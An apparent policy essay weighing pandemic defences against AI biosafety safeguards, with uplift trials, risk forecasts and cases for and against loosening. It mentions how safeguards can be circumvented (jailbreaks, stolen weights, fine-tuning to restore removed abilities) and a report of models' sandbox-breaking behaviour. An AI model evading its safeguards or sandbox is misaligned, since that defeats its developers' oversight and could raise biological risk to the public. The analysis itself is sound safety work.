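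People would also need clean rooms to eat and sleep in. Facilities that breed mice without working immune systems already keep them alive with filters, plastic barriers and careful handling. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter. But the fans would need reliable electricity, and nobody has shown that untrained households could keep such a room clean for months.

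Medicines would be harder to supply than filters. People might have to take antibiotics every day to prevent infection, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that all American antibiotic production, including drugs for farm animals, would cover only about 10% of the population. If crops died as well, he thinks Americans could live on stored food while the country built factories for edible bacteria that grow on natural gas. Fish farms already use these bacteria as feed, but he estimates that expanding production would cost about $500 billion.

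Preventing anyone from making mirror bacteria is a better defence than any of these. In Snyder-Beattie's judgement, scientists' agreement not to build them has already cut the risk by a factor of two to four.

### Whether biology favours attack or defence

A biological attack is far cheaper than the defence against it. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that producing a comparable virus would cost an attacker a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much.

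He still argues that defence wins in the long run, because a society willing to pay can protect most of its people. An attacker may be able to infect the first victims, but the pathogen still has to travel from them to everyone else, and it is too small to force its way through a wall or a good filter. Better technology should not make much difference, since even a microscopic machine would need energy to burrow through a barrier.

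Snyder-Beattie's argument about medicines is more speculative. He argues that anything that copies itself has to take in material and process it with delicate parts, so there should always be some molecule that jams those parts without harming people. He calls this the "wrench hypothesis", after a wrench thrown into a machine. Even if such a molecule always exists, researchers have to find it, check that it is safe and manufacture it in time.

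Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more concerned with the years before the defences exist. His laboratory started the detection project that SecureBio now runs. In a 2022 paper, he predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to obtain the information needed to cause a pandemic on their own, and warned that someone could release several pathogens at once. His strategy, "delay, detect, defend", would discourage research that identifies new pandemic-capable viruses and have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would use the time gained to build warning systems and stockpile protective equipment.

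Esvelt and Snyder-Beattie disagree less than their slogans suggest. Esvelt also wants respirators and germicidal light, while Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A" and spends most of his budget on it. Snyder-Beattie accepts that there is a "window of vulnerability" between when people can make a dangerous pathogen and when defences are in place. He also expects AI to help attackers sooner than defenders in one respect, because a biological design is information, whereas masks and filters must be manufactured.

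Critics of delaying access can argue that knowledge spreads eventually, so money spent on access controls only buys time, whereas a respirator stays useful for years. This is a good reason to build defences quickly, but not to drop the controls before those defences are in place. The argument that defence will win in the long run is fairly convincing for filters and walls, but they protect no one until people have them, and in late 2026 most essential workers don't. The case for delaying access is therefore stronger than the case for relying on defence to win eventually.

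### The four defences compared

The table gives American figures for coverage, because they are the most complete.

| Defence | Measured effect | Coverage today | Time to take effect | Must it suit the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 95% fewer COVID-19 cases in Pfizer's trial | None for an unknown virus; finished H5N1 doses for about 1.5% of people | 326 days to authorisation for COVID-19, then weeks for immunity and months for delivery | Yes |
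| Antivirals | Baloxavir: 29% less influenza transmission at home. Tecovirimat: no detectable benefit against mpox | Influenza drugs for up to a quarter of people, if stocks still meet the 2005 target | Days if a stockpiled drug works; usually more than a year for a new one | Yes, though one drug may work on several viruses |
| Respirators | About 10-fold less exposure for most trained, fitted wearers; no trial of constant use against a deadly disease | 7.1 million reusable ones within reach, for 27 million vital workers | At once for people who have one; three months or more for new production lines | No |
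| Far-UVC | 92% fewer live bacteria in a test chamber at roughly the stricter exposure limit; no reliable figure for infections | Very few buildings | At once where installed; years to install widely | No, though some microbes are harder to inactivate |

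## What AI biosafety safeguards do and what loosening them would mean

AI developers use biosafety safeguards to make an engineered pandemic less likely. In late 2026, the strictest of these kept most users from getting a leading model's help with professional biology, including work on vaccines and antivirals. How much danger the safeguards prevent is uncertain. Experts expect AI safeguards and checks on DNA orders to remove most of the risk that AI could add. But in the best laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, AI gave novices no detectable help.

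### How the safeguards work

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't fully reliable, so developers also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works in Claude Fable 5, which the company released publicly in June 2026. When a classifier detects a biology request it covers, the system sends it to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers instead.

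Anthropic trained the classifier on examples based on written rules about which topics to allow, and designed it to block some requests that are very probably harmless. A narrower classifier would miss more dangerous requests, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine developer or an attacker.

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls how people use it. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 therefore lists security against theft of the weights among the company's protections. Anthropic also pays people who report weaknesses and prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from users of its Mythos models for 30 days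 by default to monitor for misuse.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. In August 2026, biologists and chemists without that access were still limited to the less capable Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first life scientists had joined a Mythos access programme that the company was setting up with the US government. Anthropic had expanded the programme by 9 November, when it released the newest versions of the model (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

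The range of blocked topics has changed a lot. Anthropic (2025) described the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks. A year later, it launched the much more capable Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but Fable still blocks most biology research.

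### Which models need safeguards

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs by comparing its abilities with thresholds they set in advance.

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Models treated as having reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Mythos 5.1 and several earlier models |
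| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind | None up to Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI's High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and later models including GPT-5 |

CB-1 and High describe roughly the same danger, and Anthropic and OpenAI both apply them as a precaution. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, so it applies the protections anyway. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient would be unacceptable.

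OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent resembled Anthropic's. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI system checked whether the answer was dangerous. The company could also suspend users and report extreme cases to the police.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted research biology more broadly than CB-1 alone would require, so its safeguards depend on its uncertainty as well as on which threshold a model has passed.

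### What the laboratory trial found

The strongest evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Participants had all the materials they needed but few instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models, some of which had no biosecurity safeguards.

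Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, but they also expected AI to help far more than it did. The virologists overestimated both groups the most, perhaps because experienced scientists forget how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

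The actual percentages correspond to about five people without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the results are statistically compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by more than half. The low success rate in both groups is more informative, because it suggests that practical skill was a serious obstacle even for people with a supplied laboratory. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, but would also have to find the materials and do much more than these three tasks.

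After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a repeat trial, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

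### Evidence from newer models

AI seems to help more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. It also cites researchers who think the laboratory trials understate the danger because newer models give much better practical guidance.

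Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that people with some training may benefit most. The company asked outside specialists to work through attack scenarios with an early version of the model that had no safeguards, then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. But it also made errors of scale and guessed at important figures. People who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes more often, while others carried them into their plans.

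In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the teams with plant-disease specialists from those with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. The exercise was defensive and involved only planning, but it suggests that AI can partly replace specialist knowledge for trained scientists.

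Mythos 5.2 was moderately better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an exercise from its system card in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model remains below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would cross it.

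Outsiders have little information to check these judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outside groups a near-final version to assess other dangers. Outside specialists helped run the biology tests, but Anthropic drew the conclusions. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, the company has also said it found cases in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, and the claim met some scepticism.

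### How much risk experts think safeguards remove

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The table gives the experts' median estimates of the risk in 2028.

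| Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last row, the law requires the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material also have to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures remove about nine tenths of what AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The estimate falls to 0.4% from 1.25%; the more widely quoted 1.5% belongs to a different scenario.

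The institute's summary gives only the combined reduction in risk from all the measures. Loosening AI safeguards would add little risk if screening DNA orders accounts for most of that reduction and stays in place, but it could bring back much of the danger if the AI safeguards account for most of it. The survey also treated closed weights and protection against jailbreaks as one measure, so its results can't show how much each contributes.

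The 1.5% estimate should also be treated with caution. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast were right, the annual risk would now be around 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed people later that year, the median estimate was 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates as much as the experts' forecast implied when AI matched the virologists, perhaps because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

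Another estimate, from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers only lone attackers. It puts the annual chance that one causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The increase corresponds to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

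### What safeguards cost researchers

Safeguards also block people who are trying to prevent disease. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Its classifiers cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, which include much of the work on vaccines and antivirals. Anthropic cites live vaccines to show why it is hard to separate safe work from dangerous work, since scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers criticised the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions as soon as Fable 5 came out.

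Many of the requests blocked at launch came from people who weren't doing research. The August update mostly helped with questions about symptoms, laboratory results, schoolwork and clinical care. Anthropic argues that its alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers, so the broad block benefited early users in other fields, though not biologists.

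When safeguards block a researcher from using the best model, the researcher loses the difference in performance between that model and the one that answers instead, which may be small for some tasks. On Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common step in drug research, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. A scientist with unrestricted use of Opus 5.5 would lose little on this task, but a researcher whose requests go to Opus 5, with that model's own safeguards, could lose more.

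Anthropic's figures count blocked requests, so they can't show whether any patient has had to wait longer for a treatment. The safeguards would probably delay vaccines against a new virus less than antivirals, which take longer to design. For both, the people who most need the blocked help are professionals whom a developer could verify.

### Four ways to loosen safeguards

"Loosening safeguards" can refer to four quite different changes.

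| Change | Who gains | Who could misuse it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block fewer topics for everyone | Patients, students, doctors and, if it goes far enough, researchers | Any user | Yes, by restoring the broader classifier |
| Give more verified scientists access | Vaccine and drug developers | Malicious insiders and people who obtain access by fraud | Yes, by withdrawing access |
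| Apply safeguards only to more capable models | Users of every model below the new threshold, and developers who save money and time | Anyone using those models, including novices | Yes for models it still controls, but rebuilding safeguards takes time |
| Release the weights | Researchers who need privacy or full control of a model, and people without access to the company's service | Anyone who gets a copy, now or later | No |

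Even in the first three rows, a developer can only prevent future misuse. It can't take back what someone has already learned.

The risk of loosening safeguards depends on which topics the developer unblocks. Letting a model explain a blood test gives an attacker almost no help. Letting it help every user with advanced virology would be far riskier, because anonymous users would get the same help as vaccine researchers.

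Verified access gives researchers most of the benefit without opening the model to everyone. It also helps trained scientists most, and in Anthropic's tests they were better at catching the model's mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders are a distinct danger because they can get past checks meant for outsiders. A programme with a limited number of known users is easier to monitor than a public service, but each expansion makes careful vetting harder.

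Raising the capability threshold would have a much wider effect. If Anthropic applied biology safeguards only from CB-2 upwards, anyone could use Mythos 5.2 for biology, including the people with basic training who are the concern of CB-1. The company could reverse this later, but it took several weeks to revise even an existing classifier. If it had also stopped monitoring, it might not know what users had done in the meantime.

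Only the release of a model's weights is irreversible, because anyone can keep a copy. After release, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, verify its users or correct a faulty classifier. Some developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training. This can help, but Chan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used further training to give a biological model some of the ability it lacked.

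Many specialised AI tools for biology are already open-source. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Safeguards on general models such as Claude don't restrict these tools, but they can still limit the help that inexperienced people get with planning and troubleshooting.

### Whether outside defences can count

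The definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model could help people do, and neither mentions vaccines, respirators or any other defence against a pandemic. Anthropic considers the CB-1 risk from Mythos 5.1 low and credits only its own protections for this.

Both definitions refer to catastrophic harm, so a developer could argue that a weapon no longer belongs in the category if society could reliably contain it. To relax a whole threshold on those grounds, the developer would need to establish an upper limit on the harm from every biological weapon the model might help someone make. It would also need separate evidence on chemical weapons, which the same thresholds cover.

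Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The rationale is that safeguards on one model prevent less misuse when attackers can turn to another. Better pandemic defences would be a different kind of reason to relax safeguards, because the safeguards would still prevent as much misuse.

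## Whether a lower death toll would justify looser AI safeguards

Someone who wants to loosen AI biosafety safeguards because society can defend itself against a pandemic needs five claims to be true:

1. Defences can reduce deaths from the worst engineered pandemics.
2. They can do so today.
3. This reduction outweighs the increase in the probability of a pandemic.
4. Looser safeguards bring real benefits.
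5. Developers can restore the safeguards if the defences disappoint.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) come close to this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They contrast restrictions on what AI systems can do, or who can use them, with "adaptation", which reduces the harm once an ability has spread. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder terrorists, but it also hinders students and scientists who fight disease. They argue that the better a society adapts, the more of AI's benefits it can enjoy without unacceptable risk. But they want adaptation alongside restrictions, and don't claim that any society has adapted enough to drop them.

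### What the defences can do, and when

The main reason to doubt the first claim is that biology may favour the attacker. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the threat "offense-dominant" because pathogens copy themselves, while defence is expensive and usually starts late. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same point in a passage quoted in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*.

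Snyder-Beattie replies that a physical barrier stops a pathogen whatever its genes. This is a good argument about what defences could achieve, but the illustrative combination of respirators, far-UVC and antivirals only halves transmission. For a pathogen with an R0 of 10, transmission must fall more than tenfold before an outbreak shrinks. The first claim is therefore plausible for moderately contagious pathogens but unproven for the most contagious ones.

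The claim that defences work today is much weaker. American essential workers need about 33 million suitable respirators but can get about 7.1 million. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that no institution is clearly responsible for protective equipment, tests or treatments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to make society resilient to AI risks "uneven and largely untested".

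Supporters of loosening can answer that developers needn't wait for perfect defences, because they could relax safeguards in steps as stockpiles grow. That would be a sensible plan, but it gives developers no reason to loosen anything in 2026, because the stockpiles have to grow first.

### The break-even calculation

If looser safeguards make a pandemic k times as likely each year, deaths per pandemic must fall to 1/k of their former level to keep expected deaths the same.

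| Loosening multiplies the probability by | Deaths per pandemic must fall by |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 86% |

In the combined example with an R0 of 3, the defences cut deaths in a country of 100 million by 36%, from 940,000 to about 600,000. That would offset a k of about 1.6, far less than the k of 5 implied by the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% that experts expected if AI matched the best virologists. With a k of 5, expected deaths would rise from about 2,800 to 9,000 a year despite the defences.

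Even the 36% figure is based on respirators covering half of all transmission. The reusable respirators available today would cover about 2% of Americans. If they saved lives only by preventing infections, deaths would fall by about 0.4%, which would offset almost no increase in the probability of a pandemic. They might save many more people by allowing workers to keep the power on, but nobody has measured that effect.

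Vaccines could do far better against a slow pathogen. If infections double every two weeks, a vaccine that protects everyone by day 190 prevents nearly all of them. But expected deaths can stay high even when defences work well against most pathogens, because the deadliest pathogens account for most of the deaths. Suppose nine attacks in ten would each kill 1 million people without defences, and the tenth would kill 50 million. If defences prevent 80% of deaths in the smaller attacks and 5% in the largest, average deaths per attack fall by only 16%, from 5.9 million to 4.9 million, and the break-even k is 1.2.

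The break-even test is also lenient because it compares loose safeguards and good defences with strict safeguards and poor defences, even though a developer can keep strict safeguards once good defences exist. In the combined example, with an annual probability of 0.3%, strict safeguards and good defences leave 1,800 expected deaths a year. If loosening the safeguards multiplies the probability by 1.5, expected deaths rise to 2,700. The change passes the break-even test because 2,700 is below the original 2,800, but it adds 900 expected deaths a year compared with keeping the safeguards strict. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what people gain from looser safeguards.

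### How much loosening raises the probability

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is what experts expected from more capable AI, not from weaker safeguards. The survey's estimates with and without safeguards are more relevant. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, experts put the risk at 1.25% a year, or 0.4% with both AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders. By these estimates, removing both measures would multiply the risk by about 3.1, so deaths per pandemic would have to fall by 68% to keep expected deaths the same.

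Because the survey did not separate the two measures, dropping only the AI safeguards could multiply the probability by between 1 and 3.1. The break-even k of 1.6 from the combined example is within this range, so the survey can't show whether a lower death toll would justify dropping AI safeguards, even in a well-equipped society.

The survey also counted only epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people, so better defences would change how often an epidemic qualifies. Suppose five outbreaks would kill 150,000 people each and another five would kill 5 million each. Defences that cut every death toll by 36% would reduce the smaller ones to 96,000, below the survey's threshold. Half as many epidemics would then qualify, but their average death toll would rise from about 2.6 million to 3.2 million. Anyone who adjusted only the probability or only the severity would misjudge the benefit. Adding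 up deaths from outbreaks of every size is more reliable.

### From capability tests to expected deaths

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, offers a way to do this for lone attackers and very small groups. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a suitable virus
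- the share who would avoid being caught or stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the deaths if it does

A trial of an AI model's abilities can help estimate the second quantity. In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a suitable virus, which raises the number of people able to carry out an attack 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because he assumes most of the newly capable people are less likely than specialists to try.

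Defences change the last two quantities. Righetti estimates that 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic. If early detection and respirators lowered this to 8%, and all the defences together cut deaths per epidemic by 64%, these two reductions would roughly cancel the sevenfold increase. Splitting the target in two makes it look more achievable, though no country has shown that it can achieve either reduction.

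The sevenfold increase compares the present risk with the risk if AI had these abilities and nobody had added further protections, so it is also not an estimate of what loosening safeguards would do. Current safeguards may prevent only part of that increase, and the models may not yet have the abilities. Taken at face value, Active Site's laboratory trial of mid-2025 models implies no increase, though it was too small to settle the question.

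Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. His reviewers' median estimates had expected deaths rising from 2,000 a year to 8,000, rather than his 14,000. With such wide ranges, nobody can calculate precisely how much defence would justify a given loosening of safeguards. The model is more useful for showing which assumption people disagree about. Righetti concludes that AI with these abilities would probably require some targeted protections, since the added harm of about $100 billion a year would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

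### When defences make safeguards more valuable

If expected deaths are all that matters, defences and safeguards are substitutes, meaning each makes the other less valuable. Suppose a pandemic would kill 1 million people and safeguards cut its annual probability from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards would prevent 8,500 expected deaths a year, or about 5,400 if defences cut deaths per pandemic by 36%. With better defences, a developer should accept somewhat less inconvenience to keep the safeguards, but the safeguards remain valuable unless the defences are nearly perfect.

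Safeguards can also make defences more valuable, because a stockpile helps only if it is finished before an attack. Suppose a government needs five years to build one. If safeguards cut the annual probability of a pandemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, the chance of one in that time falls from 6% to 2%. The delay is worth much more if somebody uses it to build defences.

Safeguards and defences also work together when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe from which society might not recover. Suppose a government wants to keep the annual chance of such a catastrophe below 0.05%, and every pandemic becomes one unless defences prevent it. Safeguards that hold the annual chance of a pandemic at 0.4% would miss that target without defences. If the chance of a pandemic were 1.25%, defences that prevent catastrophe nine times out of ten would also miss it, because they would leave a 0.125% chance of catastrophe.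 Using both reduces the chance to 0.04%.

Strong defences might also discourage attacks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues doubt that threats of punishment work well against biological attackers, who may be hard to identify. They hope instead to make attackers less confident that an attack would spread or achieve anything. AI safeguards could reinforce this effect by keeping attacks difficult. An attacker might not do years of difficult work for a small result, even if they would do it for a devastating one or would accept a small result from easy work.

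But not every attacker makes such calculations. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox even though a weapon that contagious could have spread to its own people. He thinks this was partly because weapons programmes acquire bureaucratic interests. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may also look for a pathogen that the defences can't stop. So it would be unwise to count on deterrence when deciding how far to loosen safeguards.

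### What people would gain

Looser safeguards have benefits. The August 2026 update to Fable 5 mostly helped people with everyday questions, and researchers would gain much more from a model that could help with virology. Some of that research would improve defences against a pandemic. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the laboratories, factories and AI systems that drive innovation also provide security, and that overly rigid limits could hold back the tools needed to detect and stop an outbreak.

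Righetti's estimates imply 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that toll, loosening safeguards enough to raise the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points would add about 1,400 expected deaths a year. If looser safeguards also sped up medical research, they could plausibly save more people than that, since even one widely used drug can save thousands of lives a year. A large benefit could therefore justify a small increase in risk even without any defences against a pandemic.

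Verified access could provide much of the same benefit as a general loosening of safeguards, at lower risk. The case for general loosening therefore depends on the extra benefit from people without verified access, including students, independent researchers and scientists at small institutions who may struggle to get through vetting. That extra benefit is real but probably smaller than the total.

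In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions partly because such measures burden people who have done nothing wrong. They worry most about governments that license models, ban open weights or use emergency powers. Their objection is much weaker against a company's own classifier, since users can complain, apply for verified access or choose another model. It would be stronger if a government made such classifiers compulsory.

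### Whether developers can reverse a mistake

A developer that hosts its own model can restore a classifier it has removed, which makes gradual loosening attractive. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing advanced systems in stages, so that society has time to adapt and developers can monitor how people use them.

A developer can detect misuse by monitoring its users, but this won't show whether the defences work. It might find that out only during a pandemic, too late to prevent it by restoring the safeguards. Exercises and inspections could give earlier warning, but only if someone carries them out and publishes unwelcome results. Defences also deteriorate. The United States did not replace most of the N95s it released from its stockpile in 2009, and a developer that had loosened its safeguards because of that stockpile might not have noticed the shortfall until 2020.

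Competition could make it harder to restore safeguards even when doing so is technically possible. Customers will have built products around the looser model, and rivals may offer them the same access. A promise to restore the safeguards is more credible if the developer announces beforehand which events would trigger the reversal and lets an outsider judge whether they have occurred.

The duration of an increase in risk matters as much as its size. If loosening safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an AI-enabled pandemic and the developer reverses the change after six months, the total increase is 0.05 points. If the developer instead releases the model's weights, people can use them indefinitely, and the same annual increase adds about 2 points over 20 years, 40 times as much.

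### How long restrictions can work

Writers who favour adaptation often start with the falling cost of AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. As costs fall, more developers can build a model with a given ability, and some will release it without safeguards.

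In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced models by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But helping a novice make a weapon requires a fixed level of ability, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. To keep that ability scarce for decades, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more people. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes a fixed ability of this kind, so other models will probably reach it even if Anthropic never loosens its safeguards.

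Estimates of how long restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. Toner says a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects in *d/acc* (2025) that something that needs a supercomputer will work on a laptop about five years later. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

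A few months would barely be enough to set up a new respirator production line. A couple of years could be enough to fill a stockpile if a government ordered it at the start. Developing new antivirals could take longer than any of these estimates.

The spread of models without safeguards could also justify loosening OpenAI's safeguards under its framework. But the company would need evidence that a rival's model helps as much with biology as its own, since a model can match its rivals on general tests and still be worse at laboratory troubleshooting.

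Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before an AI ability spreads. She wants governments to use it to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor diseases and develop broad-spectrum antivirals. She also supports limited delays in releasing new abilities openly, which would lengthen the buffer. She thinks the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens has already begun, and admits it could be too short, particularly if AI advances very fast.

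Buterin came to accept that faster defence might not be enough. The criticism he found most compelling was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, society also has to slow down the dangerous technologies. He prefers legal liability to detailed rules because it pushes companies to prevent harm without prescribing how. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He describes both measures as temporary and hopes they would give defenders time. He distrusts central control and is reluctant to go further, because the people who decide who gets access can also make dangerous mistakes.

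Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions, though they concede that limiting access might help in the short run. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would make an attack harder to carry out but no less deadly, so their case for fewer AI restrictions doesn't rely on vaccines or respirators. They acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate for years.

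Those who want to keep access restricted doubt that the remaining obstacles are high enough. Anthropic treats biology as especially dangerous because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and says that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits may have lowered barriers that unintentionally protected people. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The laboratory trial supports their point about skill, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, but it supplied the materials and so did not test how hard they are to get.

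Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want both AI safeguards and defences against pandemics. They regard restrictions on AI as insufficient and expect some to fail, yet they still call for mandatory biosecurity tests before models are released, monitoring for misuse and incident reporting. Their position fits the evidence better than relying on either approach alone, since the stockpiles are small and the safeguards are imperfect.

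### Four kinds of loosening, four answers

AI developers can justify allowing harmless requests, such as explaining a blood test, without any pandemic defences. Today's defences could offset only a tiny increase in risk, so they can't justify opening advanced virology to every user.

There is also already a good case for giving verified scientists wider access. Better defences would reduce the harm a malicious insider among them could do, but careful vetting and monitoring matter more.

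The case for raising the capability threshold, for instance from CB-1 to CB-2, depends much more on defences. Raising it could increase the probability of a pandemic by almost as much as the safeguards now reduce it, which might be almost nothing or might be enough to triple the risk. A developer would need to know which before it could claim that defences offset the increase. Present defences would not offset even a modest one.

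Releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities in biology would require the strongest defences. They would have to work against the worst plausible pathogen, in every country, for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model, even as people found better ways to use it. A model can still be worth releasing openly if its abilities in biology are weak or if equally capable models are already available, but that is because the release adds little risk, not because society could survive the consequences.

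### Conditions that would change the answer

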